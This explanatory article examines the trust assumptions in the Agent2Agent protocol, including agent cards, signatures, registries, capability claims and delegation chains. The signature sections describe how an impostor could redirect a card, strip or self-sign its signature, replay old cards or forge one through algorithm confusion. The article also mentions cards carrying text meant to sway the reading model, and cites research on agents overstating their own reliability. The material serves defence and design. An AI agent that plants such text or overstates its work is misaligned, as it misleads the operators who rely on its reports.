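# Agent-to-agent interoperability protocols and their trust assumptions

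## What agent-to-agent protocols do and what it means to trust the other agent

Agent-to-agent protocols are shared technical rules that let AI agents find each other, hand over tasks and return results, even when different organisations build and run the agents. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs it.

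An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with little step-by-step direction. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining agentic AI*, describes software that works out the steps itself, uses other tools to carry them out, and continues without a person approving each action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, so much of what they exchange is ordinary text.

Agents become more useful when they can pass work to one another. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring manager whose agent asks specialist agents for candidates, after which another agent helps with background checks. These agents may all come from different vendors. Before A2A, engineers had to write integration code for each pair of agents and start again with every new supplier, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation,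 2026). Connecting ten agents to each other this way means writing code for 45 pairs, and connecting twenty means 190. With a common protocol, each operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent) builds the connection once. The idea is older than language models, since researchers designed KQML and FIPA-ACL for software agents in the 1990s.

### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves open

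Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is an operator's description of its agent's skills, addresses and login requirements, written in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. A message carries text, files or structured data from one agent to the other. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed. An artifact is an output of a task, such as a document or data file. The client agent looks for help and sends the task, and the remote agent receives it and returns the result.

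The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a set of operations for these objects: send a message, fetch the current state of a task, list tasks, cancel a task, and subscribe to updates. It also defines named errors, including one for when a client agent sends a message to a task that has already finished and one for when the client and server use different versions of the protocol. A task can pause while the remote agent waits for more information or a further login, which allows for work that takes days and needs a person's answer partway through.

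A2A does not govern what happens inside the remote agent between request and result, including which model it runs, which tools it calls and how it plans the work. It also sets no quality requirement that an artifact must meet before the agent may mark a task completed. A different standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers the link between an agent and its own tools.

### A contract that passes through three firms

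Suppose a company uses a planning agent to prepare its purchases, and a supplier has sent a long contract. The planning agent fetches the card of an outside firm that offers clause summaries, logs in using a method the card lists, and sends a message with the contract attached. The firm's agent opens a task, reports it as working, and starts summarizing the clauses.

Many of the clauses depend on others. For example, the termination clause applies "subject to clause 22", which points to a schedule at the back. The summarising agent acts as a client agent and sends these cross-references to a third firm's agent, which resolves them and returns an artifact. The summarising agent uses the answer in its summaries, marks the company's task completed and returns the summaries to the company.

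A sequence like this, in which each agent passes part of a task to the next, is called a delegation chain. The company is the principal, the party for whom the planning agent acts. The planning agent sees only one card, one task identifier, a few changes of state and one artifact. Whatever a vendor's agent calls inside its own process is, in Ghumare's words, "exactly what A2A does not describe". The exchange may not reveal that a third firm took part, or that parts of the contract are now stored on that firm's servers.

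### Trust assumptions and three questions

A trust assumption is something a protocol needs to be true of the other party but does not check. For example, it relies on a report of "completed" being true. The planning agent can confirm that "completed" is a valid state and that it came from the summarising firm's server. The protocol returns an error if the message is malformed, but it does not check whether the summary gets the termination clause right.

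This is not necessarily a defect, since the web delivers false pages as reliably as true ones, and people deal with the false ones through means such as reputation, contracts and courts. But those means are slow and depend on someone noticing the problem, and agents can exchange work all day without anyone reading it.

The trust assumptions fall into three groups: whether the other agent tells the truth about itself and its work, whether it is entitled to request an action or perform it, and whether anyone is watching it and can stop it.

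Trusting the other agent to be honest means trusting both its card and its result. The summarising firm wrote its own card and may have overstated what its agent can do. The result can also mislead without anyone intending it, because a language model can drop an exception from a clause and still return a fluent summary.

The summarising firm has reason to ask whether the planning agent is entitled to disclose a confidential contract at all, and the company has reason to ask whether the summarising firm is entitled to pass parts of it on. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article, quotes Kevin Paige, chief information security officer of C1.ai, who likens A2A to a dial tone that connects agents without settling who has the right to place the call. The article adds that A2A defines how an agent presents its credentials but leaves each company to decide who should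 hold them and what they should give access to.

Oversight is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because the company may not know whether anyone at the summarising firm reviews the agent's output. A2A has a cancel operation, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states only that the server will attempt to cancel, and success is not guaranteed. The company's cancel request also goes only to the summarising agent. The third firm's agent may or may not stop too, depending on how the summarising firm built its own agent.

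The answers can differ for the same agent. For example, a summarising agent may be accurate but have no right to share the contract, or it may be fully authorised but run for months without anyone monitoring it.

Ordinary connection security has the narrower job of identifying who is at the other end. When the planning agent opens an encrypted web connection, the server presents a certificate showing that it controls the firm's domain name. Encryption then keeps outsiders from reading or altering the contract in transit. The planning agent in turn presents an API key (a secret string that identifies an account), a login token or a certificate of its own. These credentials also help limit what the caller can access, since the specification requires a remote agent to list only the tasks that the caller has permission to see. But the operator decides who gets that permission, and a login identifies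 an account without showing that the company's managers wanted to share this contract outside the company.

A2A's designers presented the protocol as a partial answer, to be complemented by further standards for trustworthy agent identity, delegated authority, governance policy, security and reputation (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). There is a reasonable case for this division, since a narrow core is easier to agree on, and a hospital and a travel agency will want different rules about authority. But companies may install the core and never add the rest. Barr Moses, chief executive of the data company Monte Carlo, warns in the CBINEWS article against treating the protocols as a layer of trust, because on their own they may only produce bad answers faster.

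### Why A2A keeps agents opaque and reuses the web

At the launch, Surapaneni and colleagues set out five design principles. Three address the practical needs of large companies: login methods comparable to those businesses already use for web services, support for tasks that last hours or days, and support for audio and video as well as text. The other two affect what one agent can know about another.

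One principle, under the heading "embrace agentic capabilities", was that agents should be able to collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. In the current *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, this has become the principle of opaque execution. Agents work together using what they declare and what they send, and need not expose their plans or how their tools work. The other party cannot inspect an opaque agent's model, memory, tools or reasoning.

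The designers had two reasons for keeping agents opaque. First, vendors build agents on many different frameworks, and a standard that exposed agents' internals would have to describe all of them. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that with opacity, the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. Second, the designers did not want to reduce an agent to a tool. Google's *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents* contrasts rigid, deterministic web interfaces with agents that are "fluid and autonomous". That contrast is partly salesmanship, because A2A runs over ordinary web interfaces. The real difference is that an agent can pause a task, ask a question and resume. Opacity also has a commercial attraction, because the summarising firm can sell its summaries without showing a customer or competitor how its agent produces them.

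The burden of verification falls on the client. The "declared capabilities" in the specification are the operator's own claims, and the planning agent cannot inspect the remote agent to confirm them. It has to check the artifact or rely on someone else who has tested the agent. Compulsory disclosure would not fully solve this, because the remote agent's own server would send the disclosure, and the client would still need an independent way to confirm that it described the program actually running.

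The remaining principle was to build on existing standards. A2A uses HTTP, the web's request-and-response protocol; JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function on another computer; and server-sent events, which let a server keep sending updates over one open connection. Surapaneni and colleagues chose them because businesses already use them, which makes A2A easier to fit into existing systems. Companies can keep their firewalls, login servers and monitoring tools. But A2A also has the limits of web security, which is designed to identify and protect endpoints, not to judge the work of the agents behind them.

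### From Google project to foundation standard

Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. On 23 June 2025 it transferred the specification and the accompanying software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members. In August 2025, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, previously a rival, merged into A2A.

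Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed on 12 March 2026. It added signed agent cards, a way for clients and servers to agree on a protocol version, and support for several customers on one server. According to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), by November 2026 the stable release was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

The best date for A2A's move to the Agentic AI Foundation is 17 August 2026, because the foundation published its announcement that day and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the move the same day. Forkast gives 20 August, and the project's own post, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), is dated 27 August. The Agentic AI Foundation already hosted MCP. It is a specialist body that the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, so A2A stayed within the Linux Foundation.

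The Agentic AI Foundation argues that direct competitors will share a standard only if none of them controls it. That neutrality applies only to the text of the specification, not to the conduct of those who use it. *Ungovernable By Definition* points out that A2A came with no licensing requirement, certification programme or governance obligations. An operator can publish a valid card without anyone having examined the agent behind it.

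### How many organisations use it

In April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier. The figure measures declared backing, and the release gives no criteria for support. The supporters range from cloud providers that have built A2A into their platforms to companies that may have done much less.

Counts of actual use are far lower. In November 2026, the caption to the lead image of Rijo's explainer gave the number of users as 5 of 22 AI firms. Use is closer to what a reader wants to know, but the sample is small and the caption neither names the firms nor defines use, so reading the figure as a 23 per cent adoption rate for the industry would be a mistake.

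API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations with an agent card in August 2026, but a client built to the specification could read the cards of only ten. Some of the other cards may be unreadable because they are out of date. Version 1.0 changed the card's layout, and Ghumare considers nearly all the 2025 guides out of date on individual fields.

Public cards don't cover agents that run only inside companies, which may be a large share of the total. Rao Surapaneni, the Google Cloud vice-president who co-wrote the launch post, says in Workday's *The Rise of Agent-to-Agent Protocols* that the early focus was on single companies, where one sign-on system makes identity and trust simpler. He says exchange between companies, as in the contract example, comes next. Tencent is already connecting its messaging app WeChat to the phone assistants of Huawei and other manufacturers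 over A2A, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that these requests run with "dual authorization".

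## Agent cards: how agents find each other and what a signature proves

Before the company's planning agent can send out its contract, it has to find an agent that summarises clauses, learn where to send the work and get a login. It starts from the agent card, a description of an agent provided by that agent's operator. Every A2A server must make one available.

### From a domain name to a first message

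The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists three ways for a client agent to get a card. The client can request a file at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, on the operator's web domain. It can also query a registry, a searchable catalogue of agents. Or a developer can put the card, or its address, in the client's settings.

Every tool tries the fixed path first, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. Version 0.3 renamed the agent card file from `agent.json` on 30 July 2025, so a client built from an older guide requests the wrong path. Cards written for 1.0 should stay compatible longer. WinBuzzer's *Google is Building a Trusted Directory for AI Agents* (2026) dates version 1.0.1 to 28 May 2026, and patch releases do not affect compatibility under the specification's versioning rules.

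The fixed path only helps a client that already knows the domain. The planning agent cannot use it to find out which firms summarise contracts, and trying domains one after another would rarely find a card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, requested a card from 36.1 million registered domains and collected 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. There are probably more public cards than this, since operators can also publish them on subdomains, which requests to registered domains would miss.

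With direct configuration, the client doesn't search for an agent because a person has already chosen one. *Agent Discovery in A2A*, a guide to the three routes, describes this as the method for private and tightly connected systems, but says it is inflexible for clients that need to find new agents.

A card can also go out of date after the client fetches it. The operator's server should tell clients how long they may keep a copy, and clients should check for a new version when that time is up. Until then, the planning agent may rely on a skill or address that the firm has already withdrawn.

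Once the client agent has a card, it reads the list of skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, and may include example requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the 1.0 data formats, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". Ghumare compares the example requests to product copy. A language model usually reads the list, so the wording can influence which agent the client picks.

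Next the client picks an interface, which combines a web address, a protocol version and a binding (the way the two sides encode their messages). A2A has three standard bindings (JSON-RPC, gRPC, and plain HTTP with JSON), and an agent that supports several must offer the same functions through each. The operator lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference, and the client must take the first one it can use. Where one server hosts several agents, an interface's entry may include a short `tenant` string, which the client repeats in every request to identify the intended agent. If the client cannot use any of the interfaces, the exchange stops.

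The card also lists which of five kinds of login the agent accepts: API keys, standard web logins, two systems in which a separate login service vouches for the caller (OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect), and certificates on both sides of the connection. The client obtains the credential outside A2A. For a supplier the company has never used, this may mean waiting for someone to open an account, so discovery is not always automatic. The login fields are optional, so an operator can publish a valid card for an agent that anyone may call.

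An operator can reserve some details for customers. If the public card sets `extendedAgentCard` to true, the client agent can log in and request an extended card, which may list more skills, usage limits or settings for that customer. The client should use the extended card in place of the public one until its session ends or the card's version changes. The operator may send different extended cards to different customers, so a researcher who reviews the public card may not have seen the claims the company relied on.

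### The fourteen fields of a card

Google Cloud lists fourteen top-level fields, eight of them required, and this matches the specification. Here is a short card for the clause-summary agent, using eleven of the fourteen:

```json
{
  "name": "Clause Summary Agent",
  "description": "Summarises commercial contracts clause by clause.",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Example Clauses Ltd",
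    "url": "https://clauses.example"
  },
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.clauses.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "extendedAgentCard": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "customerKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
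    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [{ "schemes": { "customerKey": {} } }],
  "defaultInputModes": ["application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "summarise-clauses",
      "name": "Clause summaries",
      "description": "Summarises every clause and resolves cross-references.",
      "tags": ["contracts", "legal"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The next table sorts the fields by how much a client can find out for itself. The free-text column follows Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, with two additions noted in brackets.

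| Field | Required | Free text | What a client can check | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | yes | yes | that it is present | that it fits the agent |
| `description` | yes | yes | that it is present | everything in it |
| `supportedInterfaces` | yes | no | that the address answers, with a valid certificate, in the stated binding and version | that the server belongs to the named provider |
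| `version` | yes | no | whether the number has changed | that it changes when the agent does |
| `capabilities` | yes | no (but extensions have descriptions) | whether the optional functions respond | how well they work |
| `defaultInputModes` | yes | no | whether the server accepts the file type | that the agent reads it correctly |
| `defaultOutputModes` | yes | no | the file type of the result | the quality of the result |
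| `skills` | yes | yes | that each entry is complete | the ability itself |
| `provider` | no | yes | whether its domain matches the interface's | that this organisation published the card |
| `documentationUrl` | no | no | that the link works | what the documentation claims |
| `securitySchemes` | no | no (but schemes may have descriptions) | whether the login works | how the operator protects the account |
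| `securityRequirements` | no | no | whether the server refuses callers without a login | that the stated permissions are the ones it enforces |
| `signatures` | no | no | the mathematics, given the right key | whose key it is, unless the client already knows |
| `iconUrl` | no | no | that the image loads | the right to use the logo |

The interface address is the most useful line in the example card for verification. The planning agent can connect to it and confirm that the server holds a certificate for `agents.clauses.example`. It can also check that the provider's website is on the same domain. A2A doesn't require the two domains to match, and they differ in the specification's own sample card.

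A client can also partly test the `capabilities` entries. This card sets `streaming` to false, so the server must return an error if a client asks for a live stream of updates. If a card wrongly sets a capability to true, a client finds out as soon as it tries to use it.

Nothing comparable protects the skill description. "Every clause" is a claim about quality, and "resolves cross-references" omits that the firm sends them to someone else. The format allows this omission, because none of its fourteen fields is for subcontractors. It also has no field for the model behind the agent or for how long the firm keeps a customer's documents.

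Checking a card against the schema (the formal list of fields and their types) is therefore a weak test. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues wrote a validator that checks for the eight required fields, and used it mainly to discard error pages and unrelated files that servers returned instead of cards.

Even an honest operator can get the format wrong. The specification's sample card lists its login requirement under `security`, an older name for `securityRequirements`. Clients should ignore fields they do not recognise, so a client reading a card copied from that sample might treat login as unnecessary until the server refuses its request.

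### Extensions

Extensions let an operator offer features that the core protocol lacks, and features from the wider community can become part of the standard through them. For example, if the summarising firm wants to attach the number of the supporting clause to each sentence of its summaries, it lists an extension for this under `capabilities`, with a web-style identifier, a description, any settings and a flag for whether clients must use it.

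To use the extension, a client puts the identifier in an `A2A-Extensions` header on its request. The extra data then travels in the metadata of a message or artifact, under the same identifier. Designers who change an extension in a way that breaks older software must give it a new identifier, so that nobody confuses the two versions.

If the firm has marked the extension as required and the planning agent does not declare support for it, the server must return an error. If the extension is optional and the planning agent asks for a version that the firm's agent lacks, the firm's agent should ignore the request for the extension and carry on with the task. It must not switch to an older version automatically.

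Carrying on without the extension keeps agents compatible, but the company could ask for clause numbers and receive a summary without them, with no error. To detect this, the planning agent has to look for the extension's identifier in the returned artifact. Its presence only shows that the firm's agent reported using the extension. Either side can declare support for a set of rules without following them.

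### How an operator signs a card

An encrypted connection protects a card only in transit. A signature stays with the card, so a client can still check the signature when the card comes from a registry or a copy on disk. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, gives this as the main reason to use signatures as well as encryption.

The operator computes a digital signature from the text with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a single character of the text has changed, the check fails.

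That strictness is a problem for JSON because software can write the same card in many ways, such as with the fields in a different order or with different spacing. Both sides therefore first convert the card to one standard form, a step called canonicalisation. A2A uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which sorts the field names, writes numbers and text in a uniform way and removes unnecessary spaces. It keeps lists in their original order, which matters because the card lists its interfaces in order of preference.

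A2A adds two rules. The signer removes the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself. The signer also drops optional fields that hold a default value, unless the operator set them explicitly. Required fields stay even when they are empty.

Here is a smaller card for the same agent, as a client might receive it:

```json
{
  "name": "Clause Summary Agent",
  "description": "Summarises contracts.",
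  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agents.clauses.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "sum", "name": "Summaries",
      "description": "Summarises every clause.", "tags": ["legal"] }
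  ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "...", "signature": "..." } ]
}
```

Canonicalisation turns it into a single line:

```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"defaultInputModes":["text/plain"],"defaultOutputModes":["text/plain"],"description":"Summarises contracts.","name":"Clause Summary Agent","skills":[{"description":"Summarises every clause.","id":"sum","name":"Summaries","tags":["legal"]}],"supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"https://agents.clauses.example/a2a"}],"version":"2.3.0"}
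```

The signature and the empty list of extensions are gone, and the fields are in alphabetical order at every level. The entry `"streaming":false` remains because the operator wrote it explicitly, even though false is the default.

This last detail is easy to get wrong because the specification's full rules keep explicitly set defaults, but its summary of the verification steps tells clients only to remove "properties with default values". A programmer who followed only the summary would delete `"streaming":false`, get a different line of text and reject a genuine card.

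The operator then signs the line using JSON Web Signature (JWS), a general standard for signing data. JWS adds a small header with information that the verifier needs:

- `alg` names the signing algorithm, such as ES256.
- `kid` identifies the key, which is useful when an operator has several.
- `jku` is an optional web address where clients can download the public key.
- `typ` gives the type of object and should be "JOSE", the name of the family of standards to which JWS belongs.

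The signer encodes the header and the canonical card separately in base64url, which represents any data using characters that are safe in web addresses. It joins the two with a full stop and signs the result:

```text
input     = base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card)
signature = Sign(private key, input)
```

The card's `signatures` field stores the encoded header and the signature. It doesn't need to store the signed text, because the client can rebuild that from the card.

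To verify a card, the client takes a signature from it and finds the public key, either by following `kid` and `jku` or by looking in its own store of trusted keys. It then rebuilds the canonical line and checks the signature against it. A card may have several signatures, and AG2 requires only one to be valid, so an operator can change keys gradually by signing with both the old and new keys until its customers have switched.

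AG2 also requires the developer to list acceptable algorithms, so that the client does not use whichever one the card names. Otherwise an attacker may be able to choose an algorithm that treats the operator's public key as a shared secret, and forge a signature using that key, which anyone can download.

AG2 gives the same verification error whether the card was altered, the key is wrong or the algorithm is forbidden, so a developer needs further tests to tell an attack from a configuration mistake. AG2's guidance is to treat every failure as final and not retry.

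### What a valid signature establishes

Signing is optional in A2A. The specification says clients "SHOULD" verify at least one signature before trusting a card, which in internet standards allows exceptions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing the specification as it stood on 2 November 2026, interprets it the same way and adds that an unsigned card still conforms. Such a card can satisfy the schema but fail the recipient's own policy.

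Suppose an impostor copies the summarising firm's card, changes the interface address to its own server and gets the altered card into a registry. The easiest way past a signature check is to delete the `signatures` field, because a client that checks signatures only when they are present will accept the card. AG2 prevents this by rejecting every unsigned card once a developer has turned verification on, but the client can then connect only to agents whose operators sign their cards, which may exclude many honest operators.

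The impostor can also sign the false card. It generates a new key pair, puts the public key on its own web server and gives the key's address as `jku`. The planning agent downloads the key over an encrypted connection, rebuilds the canonical line and finds that the signature is correct. However, it has learned only that someone with a key signed the card.

To rule this out, the client needs to get the firm's public key from somewhere other than the card. Under the specification, clients "MAY" keep a store of trusted keys, so this too is optional. It need not be much extra work in practice, because the company has to open an account with the summarising firm to get an API key and could collect the public key at the same time. This is harder for two agents with no earlier relationship, which is when a signature would be most useful.

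A looser policy is to accept any key the firm publishes on its own domain. That stops the impostor, but the signature then depends on control of the domain, as the certificate for the encrypted connection already does. An intruder who takes over the domain can replace both the card and the published key. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues treat a compromised legitimate operator as more serious than a newly created fake one, because the intruder inherits whatever trust other companies had placed in the operator. A key the company had collected earlier would expose the substitution, provided the firm kept its private key off the web server, as AG2 recommends.

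An agent card's signature doesn't prove who signed it if the private key is public. Some internet standards print sample keys, including the private halves, so anyone can use them to produce a valid signature. Lumar's *A2A agent card* describes a check for cards signed with these keys.

An attacker could also get around the check by presenting an old card with an address that the firm has since given up. None of the card's fourteen fields records when the operator signed it or when it expires. The specification forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but every card the firm has signed with a key stays valid until that key expires or is revoked.

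In the best case, the client already trusts the firm's key and holds the current card. The signature then shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these contents and that nobody has altered them since. Because the contents include the interface address and the login requirements, a registry or an attacker cannot redirect the contract to another server without being detected. The certificate check on the address then connects the firm's key to the server that will receive the contract.

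The firm can still sign a false description. For example, the clause agent's card would verify even if the agent skipped every schedule at the back of a contract. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may contain deceptive claims about skills, or text intended to sway the model that reads it. They treat proof of origin and trustworthiness of content as separate properties.

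The signature also doesn't show which model does the work, or whether the agent has changed since the operator signed the card. If the firm replaced its model with a cheaper one and left the card alone, the canonical line would stay the same, so the old signature would still be valid.

Two clients may hold different cards for the same agent. AG2 lets an operator rewrite the card for each request and signs the new version automatically. This has ordinary uses, such as adapting a description to the customer, but it also lets an operator make different signed claims to different clients. Neither client could tell from the signature that the other had received a different card.

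### What registries add, and whom the client has to trust

Registries let a client search for an agent by what it offers, which the fixed path cannot do. Someone other than the agent's operator also decides which agents to list, but the client then has to trust that party to choose well, keep the cards current, rank the results fairly and remove bad entries promptly.

A2A does not standardise how clients query a registry. A June 2025 guide from the A2A Project left this for future work, and *Agent Discovery in A2A* said in March 2026 that the protocol still prescribed no standard interface. A client that uses three registries may therefore need separate code for each, which recreates, on a smaller scale, the integration work that A2A was supposed to remove.

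The large cloud companies all offer their own registries. Google's became generally available on 18 June 2026, with support for A2A 1.0 and 0.3 cards, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026). Amazon Web Services opened a preview in five regions in April, and Forkast dates the full release to 31 August. InfoQ (2026) lists two from Microsoft, Entra Agent Registry and Azure Agent Registry. InfoQ singles out Amazon's registry for cataloguing agents built outside Amazon's cloud and for supporting both A2A and MCP.

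Much of the demand comes from companies that have lost track of their own agents. Forkast cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 92 per cent of security and information chiefs at large enterprises lacked full visibility into the identities of their AI agents. Trust is easier to establish in this case because the company's own staff decide what goes into the catalogue, but the company still has to trust the cloud provider that stores it. Google normally offers customers logs of when its staff have accessed their content, but the release notes list these logs as unavailable for Agent Registry configurations.

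Amazon has also described adding performance data to registry records, including uptime, response times and the number of calls. This would be the first information in the process that does not come from the operator's own description. It would show whether an agent is available and how much it is used, but not whether its summaries are right.

A signature can protect a client against a registry that alters cards, but only if the client receives the whole card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version with five fields (name, description, interfaces, version and skills) and no signature. Adding the original signature would not help, because it covers text that the trimmed version omits.

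The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an attempt to build a registry that works across companies. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Narajala, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent's identity to a domain name. Their document is an internet draft, not an adopted standard. It is dated 13 April 2026 and expires on 15 October. Under the proposal, a registration authority first confirms that the applicant controls the domain, then issues one certificate for the server and another for a specific version of the agent. It records each event in a transparency log, a public record that allows entries to be added but not removed.

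GoDaddy, which sells domain names, already runs a service on this design. Its *ANS Developer Documentation* says that the operator submits the agent's details, proves control of the domain, receives the certificates, publishes entries in the domain name system (DNS, the internet's directory of names) and gets an entry in the log. Each agent has four types of DNS entry, which give the location of the card, the details for connecting, a fingerprint of the server's certificate and a link to the log. A client can therefore look up an agent through ordinary DNS without asking GoDaddy's registry each time.

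This solves part of the key problem, because a client that has never dealt with the summarising firm can learn which certificate belongs to the firm's domain from a source other than the card. But the client has to trust the registration authority to check domains properly, the certificate issuers not to make mistakes, and the DNS entries to be genuine, which is why GoDaddy says that operators should sign them. GoDaddy's example entry points to a log on its own domain, so one company handles both the registration and the record of it. If others keep copies of the log, nobody can delete an entry unnoticed, which makes misconduct easier to discover afterwards but does not prevent it.

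GoDaddy verifies the link between an agent and a domain, though its *Discover Verified* presents the result as a place to find verified agents. Registration includes no test of the agent's skills, and an operator with a new domain and a false description could complete it.

ANS tries to handle agents that change after registration. *ANS v2* (2026) describes the case where the certificate is still valid and the server is still running, but the code has changed since it was audited. ANS therefore puts the version number in the agent's name, as in `ans://v1.0.0.myagent.example.com`, so that a new version gets a new name and a new certificate. This works if the operator registers the change. If the summarising firm swaps its model and keeps calling the agent version 2.3.0, its name, certificate and log entry all remain valid.

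## Are the advertised capabilities true?

The summarising firm's card lists a skill called "Clause summaries", but none of the standard fields gives the error rate, the kinds of contract on which the agent does worse, the evidence for the claim or the claim's expiry date. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) finds the same gaps in MCP and in function calling, a convention that lets a model run outside code. All of them tell a caller how to request a service but record only whether it is offered, so a careful firm and a careless one can publish identical skill entries.

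### How an agent overclaims without anyone lying

Language models are poor judges of their own work, so a client that asks a remote agent how reliable it is may not get an accurate answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 hard programming tasks to agents running three different models. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77 per cent, but only 22 per cent of the solutions worked. The figures were 73 and 35 per cent for GPT-5.2 Codex, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut the overestimate by up to 15 percentage points. The vendors have since released stronger models, so the success rates are out of date, and the overestimates may have shrunk too.

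*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found every model tested overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Only some models lowered their estimates after failing. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists possible causes of overconfidence, including training on human feedback, long tasks, and training data that rarely shows failure or doubt. An operator that lets its agent draft the card may therefore publish exaggerated claims in good faith.

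Descriptions can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 MCP tools from 2,214 servers with their code. They found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent of the tools, and at least one in 35 per cent of the servers. The most common kind, about a third of the cases, was a description of something the code could not do. For example, one tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as asking for the user's approval first, but its code submitted the order immediately. Some developers had probably changed the code without updating the description, or described features they still meant to write. The count doesn't separate these cases from deliberate deception. The study depends on reading the code, so outsiders could not repeat it on opaque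 agents.

### Why good providers may give up

Mittal's model has two quantities. An agent's true reliability, *r*, is the probability that its result is correct for a given class of tasks. The caller sees only the agent's advertised capability, *a*, which is the claim on its card and in A2A amounts to yes or no.

The economist George Akerlof analysed this situation in 1970, using the market for used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too low and withdraw their cars. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

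If half of all clause-summary agents are right 92 per cent of the time and the other half 55 per cent, the two values Mittal uses, a client that cannot tell them apart should expect 73.5 per cent accuracy from any of them and will pay accordingly. A firm with a more accurate agent spends more on its model and testing but earns no more than a firm with a less accurate one. It can switch to a cheaper model without changing its card. As firms do this, or leave for customers who can recognise good work, the average falls towards 55 per cent.

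Strong providers can't set themselves apart by wording their cards better. If a phrase earned extra trust, every weak provider could copy it for free, and it would no longer distinguish anyone. Mittal proves that when claims are free and unchecked, no set of messages can separate strong providers from weak ones.

The paper offers theory and an illustrative simulation but doesn't measure a live network. Half the simulated providers invest in reliability at first, but within a few rounds almost none do. That result follows from the assumptions, mainly that callers see only the card and reward providers only for what they see. In practice, companies drop suppliers who let them down, and some work is easy to check, such as code that comes with tests. The argument is most convincing when strangers deal with each other and a wrong result looks right, as with a fluent but mistaken contract summary.

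### Chains of agents and votes among agents

Unreliability compounds when agents delegate. Mittal considers three agents in a chain, each right 85 per cent of the time. If one mistake anywhere spoils the final answer, all three have to be right:

```text
errors independent:                  0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61
all fail on the same contracts:                           0.85
never fail on the same contract:     1 − (3 × 0.15)     = 0.55
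```

The 61 per cent figure holds only if the agents' errors are independent. If one badly drafted schedule causes errors in the cross-reference, summarising and planning agents, those errors affect the same contract and spoil one answer instead of three. Shared errors therefore make the chain more reliable than 61 per cent, up to a limit of 85 per cent.

Checking each step also helps. If checking corrects half of each agent's mistakes, each step is right 92.5 per cent of the time and the whole chain 79 per cent. But a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent will catch fewer of them.

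Shared errors are more harmful when a client asks several agents the same question and takes the majority answer. If three agents are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. If they all fail on the same contracts, the majority is right only 85 per cent of the time, and the client has paid for two extra agents without improving accuracy.

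Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

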